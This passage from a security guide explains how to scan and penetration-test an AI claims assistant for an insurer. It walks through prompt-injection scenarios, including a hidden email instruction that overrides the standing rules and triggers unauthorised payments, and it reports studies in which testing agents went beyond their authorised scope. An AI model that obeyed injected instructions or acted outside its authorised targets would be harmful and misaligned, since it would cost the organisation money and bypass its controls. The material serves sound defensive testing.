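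The scanners raise many false alarms because they flag functions by name. Image-recognition models, for example, often use a general Python function to fetch part of an object while loading, and an attacker can use the same function. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had marked unsafe and found all of them harmless.

DITTO instead gives a language model a record of what the file does with each suspicious function. It takes about four seconds per file, while the others take a quarter of a second or less. Its results depend on the language model used. With one alternative model it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with another it made no errors.

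A scanner can also run the file on an isolated machine and monitor what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) introduces a scanner of this kind called ModelShield, which records the requests that a model makes to the operating system. In a test on 336 files, it raised no false alarms but detected only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything the scanner classifies as harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. These count as misses if "malicious" means that a file contains unwanted code, but not if it means that the file causes damage. Other missed files failed because they needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked.

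A tool's measured detection rate can depend heavily on who tests it. In the same comparison, Fickling detected only 2 of the 84 malicious files, but Qin and colleagues, whose collection includes almost all of those files, found that it missed hardly any. Differences in the version, the settings and how each team turned the tool's output into a verdict could all have contributed. Before relying on a published rate, an insurer should run the tool on a few known files.

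ModelShield also scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, about 1 in 2,600. The paper classes two of them as real-world malware. One of these was downloaded 108 times over three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had detected it. Its file was about 10 kilobytes, though its description implied a model of about 300 megabytes, a mismatch that an assessor can check for without a scanner.

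### Connectors and add-ons for agents

Agents reach tools through connectors, programs that turn a model's request into an action in another system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Agents also use skills, which are folders of instructions, and often scripts, for a particular task. The insurer's programmers might download a skill that their coding agent uses to prepare a software release.

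Scanners for these add-ons read the instructions, scripts and tool descriptions. Some search for known patterns, while others ask a language model what the add-on is meant to do. Pattern searches can easily miss a harmful step written as an ordinary English sentence that looks like part of the setup. A language model catches more of these steps but also flags harmless skills that have good reason to install software or ask for a key. A skill written in good faith can also be vulnerable, for example if it tells the agent to open a web page and follow any steps it finds there.

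*SkillSecurer* (2026) lists Cisco Skill Scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard among the scanners that companies maintain. Three other papers measured detection. *MalSkillBench* (2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested skills from sources not used in its training data.

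| Paper | Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench*, June | Sentry Skill Scanner | 98.4% | 23% |
| | Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2% |
| | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, August | Cisco, local analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| | SkillSpector, fixed patterns | 0% | 0.6% |
| | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*, November | Cisco, by number of alerts | 91% | 55% |
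| | Cisco with a language model | 85% | 67% |

None of these scanners detected most malicious skills while flagging few harmless ones. The detection rate for Cisco's scanner ranges from 2.5 to 91 percent because the papers used different skills and settings, so neither figure describes its performance in general.

Scanners also give conflicting results on the skills people install. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged about 19 percent of the skills, but only 33 skills were flagged by all five. The true number of malicious skills could be anywhere in that range or outside it. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), for example, treats security research tools as a separate group whose classification depends on context. That study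 also found 82 marketplace skills that hid a malicious purpose behind a useful function.

The insurer is better off approving skills individually. If its programmers use 15 skills and reading each one takes ten minutes, the review takes two and a half hours. The insurer can then record a checksum for each skill and reread a skill only when its checksum changes.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company scans 10,000 model files, of which 20 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95 percent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It finds 19 malicious files and misses one, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless files. Only 19 of its 119 alarms, or 16 percent, are true, because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones.

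Real scans can produce an even higher share of false alarms. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports that four static scanners together flagged 565 files out of 10,000 from Hugging Face. People inspected the flagged files and confirmed 8 of them (1.4 percent) as malicious.

These numbers determine how many people the work needs. If checking an alarm takes 20 minutes, the company in the example needs 40 hours to find 19 malicious files, about two hours each. The 565 alarms in the real case would take 188 hours, or more than 23 hours for each malicious file. Staff who have dismissed fifty false alarms in a row are likely to check the next one less carefully.

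A second scanner can help if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would also flag 18 of the 19 malicious files and only one of the 100 harmless ones. But scanners often make the same mistakes. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe. Because the insurer needs only a few model files, it can more easily investigate every alarm or choose models in a format that can't contain code.

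A vendor could truthfully advertise the scanner in the example as 99 percent accurate, since it classifies about 9,899 of the 10,000 files correctly. But a program that never flags anything would be 99.8 percent accurate. The vendor could also test the scanner on a collection that is half malicious, where about 99 percent of its alarms would be true. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then estimate how many alarms to expect on the buyer's own files.

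### Scanners that send attack prompts

A prompt scanner has three parts: a set of attack prompts, a sender that delivers them to the model or application, and a judge that decides from each reply whether the attack worked. The scanner reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge marked as successful.

Garak, from NVIDIA, has one of the broadest prompt sets. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories in garak, usually with one to five tests each. Garak's web page shows only totals, so an assessor has to open the file of saved replies to see what went wrong. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) also names Microsoft's PyRIT, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as widely used. Promptfoo runs tests listed in the user's configuration file, while PyRIT and a newer tool, DeepTeam, let users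 assemble their own attack procedures. OWASP's Agent Security Regression Harness, which SC Media presented in July, checks whether an agent fails against known threats in user-defined scenarios.

The insurer has to adapt two of the three parts for the claims assistant. The sender must deliver an email, because the assistant has no chat window. The judge must check the payment records as well as the reply, because the assistant could send a refusal and still pay. The scan should run on a test copy that cannot pay out real money.

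In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much results from the scanner garak depend on its judges, which decide whether an attack succeeded. Most of these judges apply fixed rules, such as searching a reply for certain words, and can mistake a refusal that repeats part of the attack for a success. The team ran 25 attack categories against three models, then had a language model judge the same replies. The two judges disagreed on more than 5 percent of the replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. Changing the judge can therefore change the reported success rate even when the model's replies stay the same.

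Erez and colleagues used another language model as a reference to estimate which judge was right. Garak's judges agreed with it 72 percent of the time and the language-model judge 89 percent. The reference model is imperfect, and agreed with a human, the paper's first author, on 93 percent of 200 replies. Fixed rules did better than the language-model judge in four of the 22 categories. Replacing all of garak's judges added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, but replacing only the worst few added 15 cents and raised agreement with the reference to 82 percent.

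The insurer should read a sample of replies itself, perhaps 25 that the judge marked as successful attacks and 25 that it marked as failures. This would show whether the judge is badly wrong, and the insurer can also use the judge's error rates in the sample to correct the attack success rate.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode could make AI agents take forbidden actions. Dreadnode uses an AI agent as the attacker. Each tool attacked 46 scenarios in ten existing agent applications, three times per scenario, and separate software checked the applications' records to see whether the forbidden action had happened. PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4 percent), and DeepTeam in 29 (21.0 percent).

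Together, the four tools succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, only three more than the best single tool. All four succeeded in 12 of those 18, so buying a second scanner may add little. None succeeded in the remaining 28 scenarios, but this result alone doesn't show whether the agents resisted or the attacks were too weak.

One of those 28 closely resembles the claims assistant. The attacker writes instructions into an invoice to make a banking agent pay the attacker's account. The attack failed in all twelve runs, but each run allowed only one injected text. If its own scan finds nothing, the insurer should check the logs to confirm that each hostile email reached the model, because a spam filter that deleted them all would also produce a perfect score.

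### The June 2026 survey on missed flaws

In a survey published in June 2026, 78 percent of security staff said that fully automated scanning tools had missed critical vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*. The sponsor, Cobalt (2026), surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners. Cobalt sells penetration tests carried out by people, so it benefits if customers distrust automation. The respondents worked at organisations with more than 500 employees, according to Salivio (2026) in *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws*, so the results may not apply to a small insurer.

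The 78 percent is the share of teams that reported at least one missed flaw, not the share of flaws that scanners miss. A team could answer yes whether it had found one missed flaw in a thousand scans or its scanner missed half of all flaws. Teams usually learn of a miss only when someone, possibly an attacker, finds the flaw later, so some that reported none may never have checked.

The survey's other headline figure fell from 29 to 9 percent in a year. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI automation for testing, but Cobalt calls full automation a "preferred approach". Organisations can change their preference without changing what they do, so the figure doesn't establish that 20 percent of them have stopped relying entirely on automated tests.

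### Ordering the results and scanning again

A long list of findings needs an order. The assessor asks whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether an attacker could reach it in this system, and what it would expose. A published severity score helps less at this stage, because it usually describes the flaw in general and not the insurer's system. Four findings about the claims assistant might rank as follows:

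| Finding | Exploited in practice? | Who can reach it? | What it exposes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the software that opens email attachments | Yes | Anyone who sends an email | Mailbox and claim files | Today |
| Working payment key in the programmers' code | No sign of use | Any programmer | Payments | Today |
| Open model server used for tests | Unknown | Anyone on the internet | Invented data only | This week |
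| Flaw in a reporting library | Yes | Nobody, as the program never calls the function | Nothing at present | Next update |

The flaw in the reporting library ranks last because the system doesn't call the vulnerable function, even though attackers exploit the flaw in other systems. The assessor should record this reason, because a programmer may start using that function next month.

Each scan needs both a trigger and a maximum interval. These would suit the insurer:

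| Scan | Trigger | At least |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Any change to the software | Daily, because the lists change |
| Internet exposure | A new server or firewall rule | Weekly |
| Credentials | Before anyone publishes code | Weekly, including logs |
| Model files | Before the first load, or a changed checksum | Whenever the scanner gets new rules |
| Connectors and skills | Before installation and each update | Monthly |
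| Attack prompts | A new model version, instruction, tool or document source | Monthly |

In *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey of 158 practitioners by the security-tool company Pentest-Tools.com, 49.4 percent said they test AI systems only when a stakeholder requests it. Only 20.3 percent had a procedure for sorting large numbers of AI-generated findings. All respondents already used AI-assisted tools, so organisations in general may be less prepared.

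Frequent scans also repeat old findings. In Cobalt's data, the average time to fix a security problem in an AI system rose from 19 to 36 days over a year. At that speed, a weekly scan reports the same flaw about five times before anyone fixes it. The insurer should link each repeat to the original finding, so that nobody investigates the flaw again or counts it more than once.

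## Running a penetration test on an AI application

A penetration tester tries to combine weaknesses that a scanner reports one at a time. For example, the tester might use an email to influence the model, use the model to reach the payment software, and exploit a missing limit in that software to take money. The test ends with a demonstrated harm or a record of where each attempt failed.

### Three services with similar names

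A penetration test shows what an attacker could do to one organisation through one system. Buyers often confuse it with two other services. Red teaming for harmful content checks whether a model will produce text that its developer wants it to refuse, such as insults or instructions for making a weapon. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, such as breaking into a network without help.

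A content red team testing the claims assistant might report that it provoked the assistant into insulting a claimant. A capability evaluation might show that the underlying model can write working attack code. The insurer could not learn from either result whether a stranger can obtain 500 euros by email.

The terms "AI red teaming" and "penetration testing" overlap. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* describes AI red teaming as a blend of offensive security tactics and checks for bias, toxicity and reputational harm. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, counts simulated attacks on a model as part of red teaming. It leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides but includes instructions for penetration tests of agents. A client who orders "AI red teaming" could therefore receive any mixture of these tests. The insurer can avoid this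 by copying the harms from its scope statement into the order and requiring the tester to try to cause each one.

### Permission and rules

OWASP's current manual, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026), divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most of the decisions that can get a client into trouble are made during planning.

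The tester needs written permission from someone entitled to give it, because unauthorised access to a computer system is a crime in many countries. The insurer can authorise attacks only on what it controls. For the hosted model, it should check the supplier's terms and get the supplier's written consent, covering the accounts, dates and IP addresses the tester will use. Otherwise the supplier could mistake the test for abuse and suspend the insurer's account, which would stop the handling of real claims. The companies that host the mailbox and process the payments may also have to agree.

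If the supplier refuses, the tester can still examine most of the insurer's own software. The tester replaces the model with a small program that sends the payment software the worst requests a fooled model could make. This shows how the payment software would handle those requests, but not how easily an email could fool the real model.

The rules on data should limit the test to invented claimants. If a real claimant's file appears, the tester stops, notes the claim number without copying the contents, and phones the insurer. The rules also cover the tester's own tools. Pasting results into a hosted model reveals the insurer's weaknesses to the model's supplier, so the contract should name that supplier and specify how long it keeps prompts.

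A spending limit matters because each test email uses the paid model. At 5 cents each, 2,000 emails cost 100 euros, but an email that makes the assistant search repeatedly could cost many times more than the others. The insurer might limit spending on the test account to 300 euros.

The rules for the claims assistant could, for example, require the test to stop after a payment to a real account, a delay of more than ten minutes in handling real claims, or any sign that an actual intruder is already inside. Each side names a person who will answer the phone throughout the test.

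The parties also choose where to test. OWASP advises using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For the insurer, this means testing a close copy of the production system, connected to a test bank account. Before starting, the tester compares the two systems' settings, since a copy without the real approval rule would produce a false finding.

### How much to tell the testers

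A tester can start with nothing but the insurer's email address, with the access of a policyholder or employee, or with the full documentation and source code. The first option shows how much a stranger can find out, but it takes time. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the OWASP manual, describes a reconnaissance phase in which testers may infer the model family from how a system refuses unsafe requests. If a tester charges 1,200 euros a day and spends three days on reconnaissance, the insurer pays 3,600 euros for information it already has in its bill of materials.

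The insurer would do better to give the tester the bill of materials, the standing instructions and the payment rules, but require the attacks to be sent from an outsider's mailbox. The report should state what the tester knew, because most fraudsters may be unable to carry out an attack that depends on reading the source code, though a former programmer still could.

### Mapping inputs, tools and permissions

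The tester next lists every place where outside text enters the system and every action the system can take. For the claims assistant, the inputs include the subject line, body and attachments of each email, and the responses from the payment software. They also include the claim files, which are easy to overlook. If the insurer stores incoming emails in those files, hostile text from an email received in March can reach the model in June, while it handles someone else's claim.

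OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers:

| Layer | What the tester could try on the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Model reasoning | Use an email to turn the assistant from assessing a claim to paying it |
| Tool execution | Send the payment software a changed account, a negative amount or the number of a closed claim |
| Infrastructure | Look for exposed credentials, attack the software that opens attachments, and try to make the assistant suppress its own log entries |
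| Communication between agents | Send the claims manager's workflow a false message that appears to come from the assistant |

Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, also from OWASP and dated November 2025, uses application, model, data and infrastructure layers. This division is compatible with the earlier one. The data layer is a useful reminder to test whether a fraudster can get a false document into the claim files and influence later decisions.

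The tester takes the first scenarios from the insurer's threat intelligence and others from the map. Before attacking, the tester confirms that the controls work in normal use, because a payment refused during the test proves little if the payment software was refusing every payment that day.

In the Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide, testers first try individual prompts and then attack the entire system. Trying individual prompts takes little effort and shows which kinds of wording influence the model. Tests of the whole system then show whether that influence leads to harm. OWASP also recommends testing single messages and longer exchanges separately, because an attack that fails in one message may succeed after ten. For the claims assistant, testers would carry on an email exchange in which each message they send goes slightly further than the last.

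To test an attack through stored documents, the tester submits a document by the same route as a claimant. The tester then needs to confirm that the search returns the document before checking whether the model acts on its contents.

The tester also attacks the surrounding software with conventional methods, such as a malformed attachment meant to take control of the server that opens it.

### One email, from inbox to bank

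In the central scenario for the insurer, Adler, the invented claimant from the access tests, sends an email reporting a broken window but attaches no invoice. The insurer's rules forbid payment without one. The email also contains a hidden instruction to pay immediately. The testers check whether the insurer issues a payment, which control should have stopped it, and which log should show what happened.

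Assume that the insurer has by now introduced staff approval for payments of 100 euros or more. The tester writes down the expected controls and records before sending anything:

| Stage | Control that could stop the attack | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | Mail filter | Filter's decision and the message number |
| Model reads it | Standing instructions and the model's training | Full input and output, with the model version |
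| Model requests a payment | Limits on which tools it may call | Claim number, amount and account in the request |
| Payment software handles the request | Account check and staff approval | Reason for refusal, or the approver's name |
| Bank transfers the money | Limit on the test account | Bank statement |

The tester sends three versions of the email, each in 40 different wordings. The first asks for 450 euros to be sent to an account that isn't in Adler's policy record. The model requests a payment in 6 of the 40 attempts, and the account check refuses all 6. The second asks for 450 euros to be sent to Adler's own account. The model requests 7 payments, and all 7 wait for an approver, who rejects them because there is no invoice.

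The third version is a request to pay 90 euros to Adler's own account. The model makes 5 requests, and the bank receives 5 payments. The account is correct and the amount is below the approval threshold, so neither control applies. The payment software does not check for an invoice. The requirement for one exists only in the standing instructions, which the email overrode.

The payment log lists five small transfers to a genuine policyholder, which nobody would notice among 120 payments a day. The evidence is in the record of the model's input, which contains the email but no invoice. The insurer therefore finds that the payment software lacks a check and that no alert compares payments with invoices.

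The model was about equally easy to fool in all three versions, and the results differed because of the software behind it. If the tester had sent only the first version, they would have reported that the assistant withstood the attack. The counts only estimate how often the model is fooled, which needs a separate calculation.

Another scenario targets the approver. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusion or fatigue can get a request past an approver who would normally stop it. The tester could send the 450-euro version late on a Friday, with a story about a family without heating. The approvers' manager should know about the test in advance, but the approvers shouldn't. If an approver allows the payment, the report should describe the weakness in the procedure without naming the person.

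### Proving harm without causing it

The five payments went to a test account, so they prove the weakness without costing the insurer anything. To demonstrate a data leak, the tester can reuse the code word in Brandt's invented letter and stop as soon as the application reveals it. Copying 1,000 real letters would add little to the proof and would itself be a data breach.

Testers can also use markers to detect leaks from training data. In a system with retrieval, the search may have fetched the marker from a stored document, so the tester first has to check that no retrieved passage contained it. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, considers a marker in a model's output definitive proof of a training data leak, which is too strong for these systems.

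*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's guide, suggests measuring how far an attacker could get by deliberately compromising an agent and trying its credentials on the systems connected to it. At the insurer, the tester would log in to each system with the assistant's credential, record what the credential opens, and log out. A list showing that it opens the mailbox, the claim files and an old reporting database is enough for the insurer to act on.

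### Report, repair and retest

Each finding in the report should include the steps to reproduce it, the number of attempts and successes, the configuration, and the log entries that prove the result. OWASP asks for observed rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also treats gaps in coverage as findings. If the tester ran out of time before trying attachments, the tester should state that in the report, or the insurer will assume that attachments are safe.

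The insurer could fix the 90-euro weakness by rewording the system prompt, but OWASP warns that controls that exist only there "are not enforced against injection". A better fix is to make the payment software refuse any claim without an invoice number entered by a staff member, although a forged invoice could still deceive that person.

For the retest, the tester first sends requests without an invoice number straight to the payment software, which should refuse all of them. The tester then resends the 40 emails and adds some with new wording, since the repair might block only the original wording. Finally, the tester submits 20 honest claims with invoices, which should still go through, to check that the repair didn't stop the fraud by stopping all payments.

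NeuralTrust describes two further steps in the July 2026 draft of the OWASP manual. Each confirmed attack gets a matching detection rule, and successful attacks become automatic tests that run whenever the software changes. For the insurer, the detection rule triggers an alert for any payment without an invoice. The automatic test would detect if a programmer later removed the new check.

Some repairs can't wait for the retest. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability has fallen to minus seven days, so attackers often use a flaw a week before a patch exists. The figure covers flaws in software products, not arrangements like the insurer's, but the insurer can be equally cautious by sending all payments to staff for approval until the programmers finish the repair.

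Testing companies also publish statistics on repairs, which clients use to judge whether AI applications are in a worse state than other software. A fair comparison needs the share of findings rated serious, the share that clients repaired and the time the repairs took, for both kinds of software and on the same severity scale. Cobalt's average repair time of 36 days for AI systems is only one of these numbers.

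An average repair time can even make the worse repair record look better. For example, a testing company might find 20 serious flaws in AI applications and 100 in web applications. Its clients repair 4 of the AI flaws in an average of 15 days and 70 of the web flaws in an average of 40 days. The AI average is much shorter, but 80 percent of the AI flaws are still open, compared with 30 percent of the web flaws. That average covers only the few AI flaws that were easy to fix. A client should therefore ask what share of flaws is still open after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

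### Human testers, automated tools and AI agents

The insurer can hire people, run automated tools, or let AI agents plan and carry out the attacks. Automated tools are the cheapest way to send hundreds of emails and repeat them after every change, but a person still has to fit them to the application. In *LLMHaxor Update*, Geoff Walton (2026) of the testing company TrustedSec finds that this has become easier, though testers still have to keep sessions alive, renew access tokens and format messages correctly. Otherwise, Walton warns, they may be testing a different layer from the one they intended.

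In the best recent comparison of people and agents, *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 testers eight hours to attack the same network. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly chose one of each pair to work with an AI coding agent (Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), while the other could not use any language model. The agent also attacked the network once on its own.

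| Result | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, average | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Score weighted by severity, average | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Testers with findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | None |
| Testers who went out of scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions, total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

Working alone, the agent had more findings and a higher score than the average person, but it never got past the outer part of the network. It kept working on one application and found many separate weaknesses there. One human tester whose agent had stalled on the same application moved it to another, and from there the agent got inside the network. A client who counted findings would have ranked the solo run above most of the people who got inside.

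Testers working without the agent made 62 distinct findings, including 16 that no assisted tester made, and 11 of those 16 were high or critical. The highest individual score, 158, also went to a tester without the agent. Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network entered through the same application, while two unassisted testers got in through a gateway that nobody in the assisted group exploited. A second tester who uses the same model may therefore add less than one who works differently.

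Running the model cost about 5 percent of the testers' fee of 1,000 yuan (about $150), but it created more work for the people who checked the results. They examined 411 candidate findings from the assisted group and 139 from the other group. They rejected 25.5 percent of the assisted group's findings and, judging by the averages, about 19 percent of the other group's, so most of the extra work came from the larger number of findings. At half an hour per finding, checking one assisted tester's results would take about ten hours, which is longer than the test. One report placed stolen credentials on the wrong machine, and another described an account takeover that the tester had never demonstrated.

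*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows why clients should check which configuration of an agent a price refers to. The study compared ten professionals with several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, placed second overall, and 82 percent of its submissions were valid. It cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. A version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and only 55 percent of its submissions were valid. The models date from 2025, so current agents probably perform better.

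In that study, ARTEMIS made some errors that a person would spot immediately. It reported successful logins when the site had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten human testers found in a remote console with a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the human testers gave up on because their browsers would not load the page.

Models can differ much more in price than in what they find. ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* reports a test of eight models by Ridge Security on deliberately vulnerable systems. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 63 percent at $217 per run, about 40 times the price of Gemini 3 Flash, which covered 52 percent at $5.42. Grok 4.5 had the highest coverage, at 77 percent. Ridge concluded that the software around the model matters more than the model, but it has an interest in that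 conclusion because it supplied the software for the test.

Prices per run also leave out some costs. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* notes that its figures exclude the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a particular target and paying anyone who works with it. The useful price for the insurer is the total bill divided by the number of findings a person has confirmed.

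OWASP compared people guiding an AI with autonomous agents, using live cybersecurity targets. Its *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (October 2026) reports that both approaches reduced but did not eliminate the expertise an attack needs. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while attacks guided by a person could be quieter. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a review of earlier research, likewise describes many AI scanning techniques as brute force and human probing as more discreet.

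A noisy test shows little about whether quieter attacks would be detected. If an agent sends 600 similar emails in an hour and the insurer's staff notice, the insurer has learned that it can detect a careless attacker, but not whether it would catch a patient fraudster who sends one email a week. The study by Lin and colleagues also doesn't show whether its agents would have escaped detection, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked.

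Sellers make stronger claims. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) claims that agents from XBOW, which sells autonomous penetration tests, matched a senior tester's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes. That is about 86 times as fast, but the comparison is with one tester. HackerOne, whose business depends on both human testers and AI, argues for combining the two. The figures from Yu and colleagues also support a combination, but with a warning about scope.

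The targets in these comparisons were networks, websites and deliberately vulnerable systems, which resemble the software around the claims assistant more than the assistant itself. None of the comparisons measures skill at attacking an AI application through its inbox. The insurer could reasonably use an agent to test the surrounding software and an automated tool to send the email variants, while a person in charge designs the payment scenarios and confirms every finding.

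The insurer should also run the agent more than once. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) point out that a single run is rarely representative. They recommend merging the distinct findings of several runs as well as reporting the average. If three runs find 8, 7 and 9 flaws but only 12 different ones between them, the insurer has 12 flaws to repair, not 24. Five of the paper's six authors work for the security company Ethiack.

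### Keeping the test inside its limits

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation compromised Hugging Face systems. A month later, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three companies involved one testing company. Clients therefore have to assess the testing companies they hire, including any environments those companies share among clients.

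Yu and colleagues show how an agent can leave its scope while a person is watching. In one case, the agent offered an out-of-scope network as a next step and the tester selected it. The agent took the selection as authorisation and carried on even after recognising that the network was not in the original scope. In another case, the agent refused to test networks outside the scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run. Yu and colleagues conclude that the system should enforce scope limits, for example by checking each tool call against a list of authorised targets.

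The insurer can ask the testing company for the same kinds of evidence that it would want for its own controls:

- **Network limits.** Which addresses can the agent reach, and what blocks the rest? The company should demonstrate a harmless connection to an address outside the list, which should fail.
- **Stopping.** Who watches the agent, and how quickly can that person stop it? Lin and colleagues had a team member watching at all times and three independent ways to stop a run: ending the program, shutting down its machine and cutting its network connection. They observed no out-of-scope actions.
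- **Credentials.** Which passwords and keys can the agent read? It should have none that belong to another client or to the testing company's own systems.
- **Shared suppliers.** Which cloud hosts, model suppliers and testing platforms does the company use, and which of them also serve other clients? Could an agent working for one client reach another client's data?
- **Incidents.** Has an agent ever left its test environment, and what did the company change afterwards? How soon would it tell the insurer about a new case?
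- **Results.** Where does the company keep its findings, who can read them, and when does it delete them?

The last question matters because the report contains working instructions for taking money from the insurer, and anyone who stole it before the repair could follow them without doing any testing.

OWASP also publishes criteria for evaluating AI red teaming providers, listed on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. The insurer can use them to compare bids, but should still ask each testing company to demonstrate the failed connection before the contract begins. Without that demonstration, the insurer would be relying on the agent's instructions, the same weakness that let the 90-euro payments through.

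## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated harmful result. In the penetration test, 5 of the 40 emails asking for 90 euros led to a payment, a rate of 12.5 percent. Forty attempts are too few for a useful estimate, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 26 percent. Suppose the tester sends another 200 emails before the insurer repairs the weakness, using 40 new wordings five times each, and six of the emails lead to a payment. The rate for these emails is only 3 percent because the new wordings were less effective, even though the assistant is the same.

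A report that gives an attack success rate also has to state what counted as success, who or what judged it, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence.

| The report states | For the 200 emails | How another choice would change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The test bank account receives money that the insurer's rules do not allow | Requiring the reply to hide the payment as well could lower it |
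| Who or what judged it | The bank statement | A judge that reads only the replies would miss a payment behind a polite refusal |
| How many attempts | Each email counts as one attempt | All six payments came from two wordings, so counting by wording gives 2 of 40, or 5 percent |
| Whether the attacker adapted | The tester wrote every email before seeing any result | Rewriting the emails after each failure would probably raise it |

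### The range around a rate

The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit an observed count. If p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For six payments in 200 attempts, this gives about 1.4 to 6.4 percent. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events, and gives a range from zero to zero after a test with no successes.

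If each email has an independent 3 percent chance of success, a fraudster who sends 50 has a 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. Using the two ends of the Wilson interval instead of 3 percent gives about 50 and 96 percent. Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps even if the model is no harder to fool. If the software sent a policyholder's claims to staff after three emails, the chance of a payment would fall to about 9 percent per policy.

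If none of the 200 emails had led to a payment, the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent, because at that rate, 200 emails would lead to no payments about one time in twenty. The rule of three approximates this 95 percent upper confidence limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 attempts without a success to rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence.

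Ruling out rare harms this way quickly becomes too expensive. To exclude a rate of 1 in 100,000, the insurer would need about 300,000 failed attempts, which would cost 15,000 euros at 5 cents each. Kaur compared eight public test suites with the sizes they would need and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If the insurer's worst case is an email that extracts thousands of claim files, a limit on files per request in the search software is better evidence than any affordable number of test emails.

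### When attempts are not independent

The 78 percent figure is correct only if every email has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The test results contradict this, since two of the 40 wordings each worked three times out of five and the other 38 never worked. If those shares are close to the true ones, a fraudster who picks one wording at random and sends it 50 times has about a 5 percent chance of getting a payment, compared with a 60 percent chance on the first email for one who already knows an effective wording.

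The Wilson interval for the 200 emails is also too narrow, because five copies of one wording provide less information than five different wordings. Two of the 40 wordings worked, which gives an interval of about 1.4 to 16.5 percent for the share of wordings that work.

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a similar pattern in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of indirect prompt injection against an agent doing ordinary tasks. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others.

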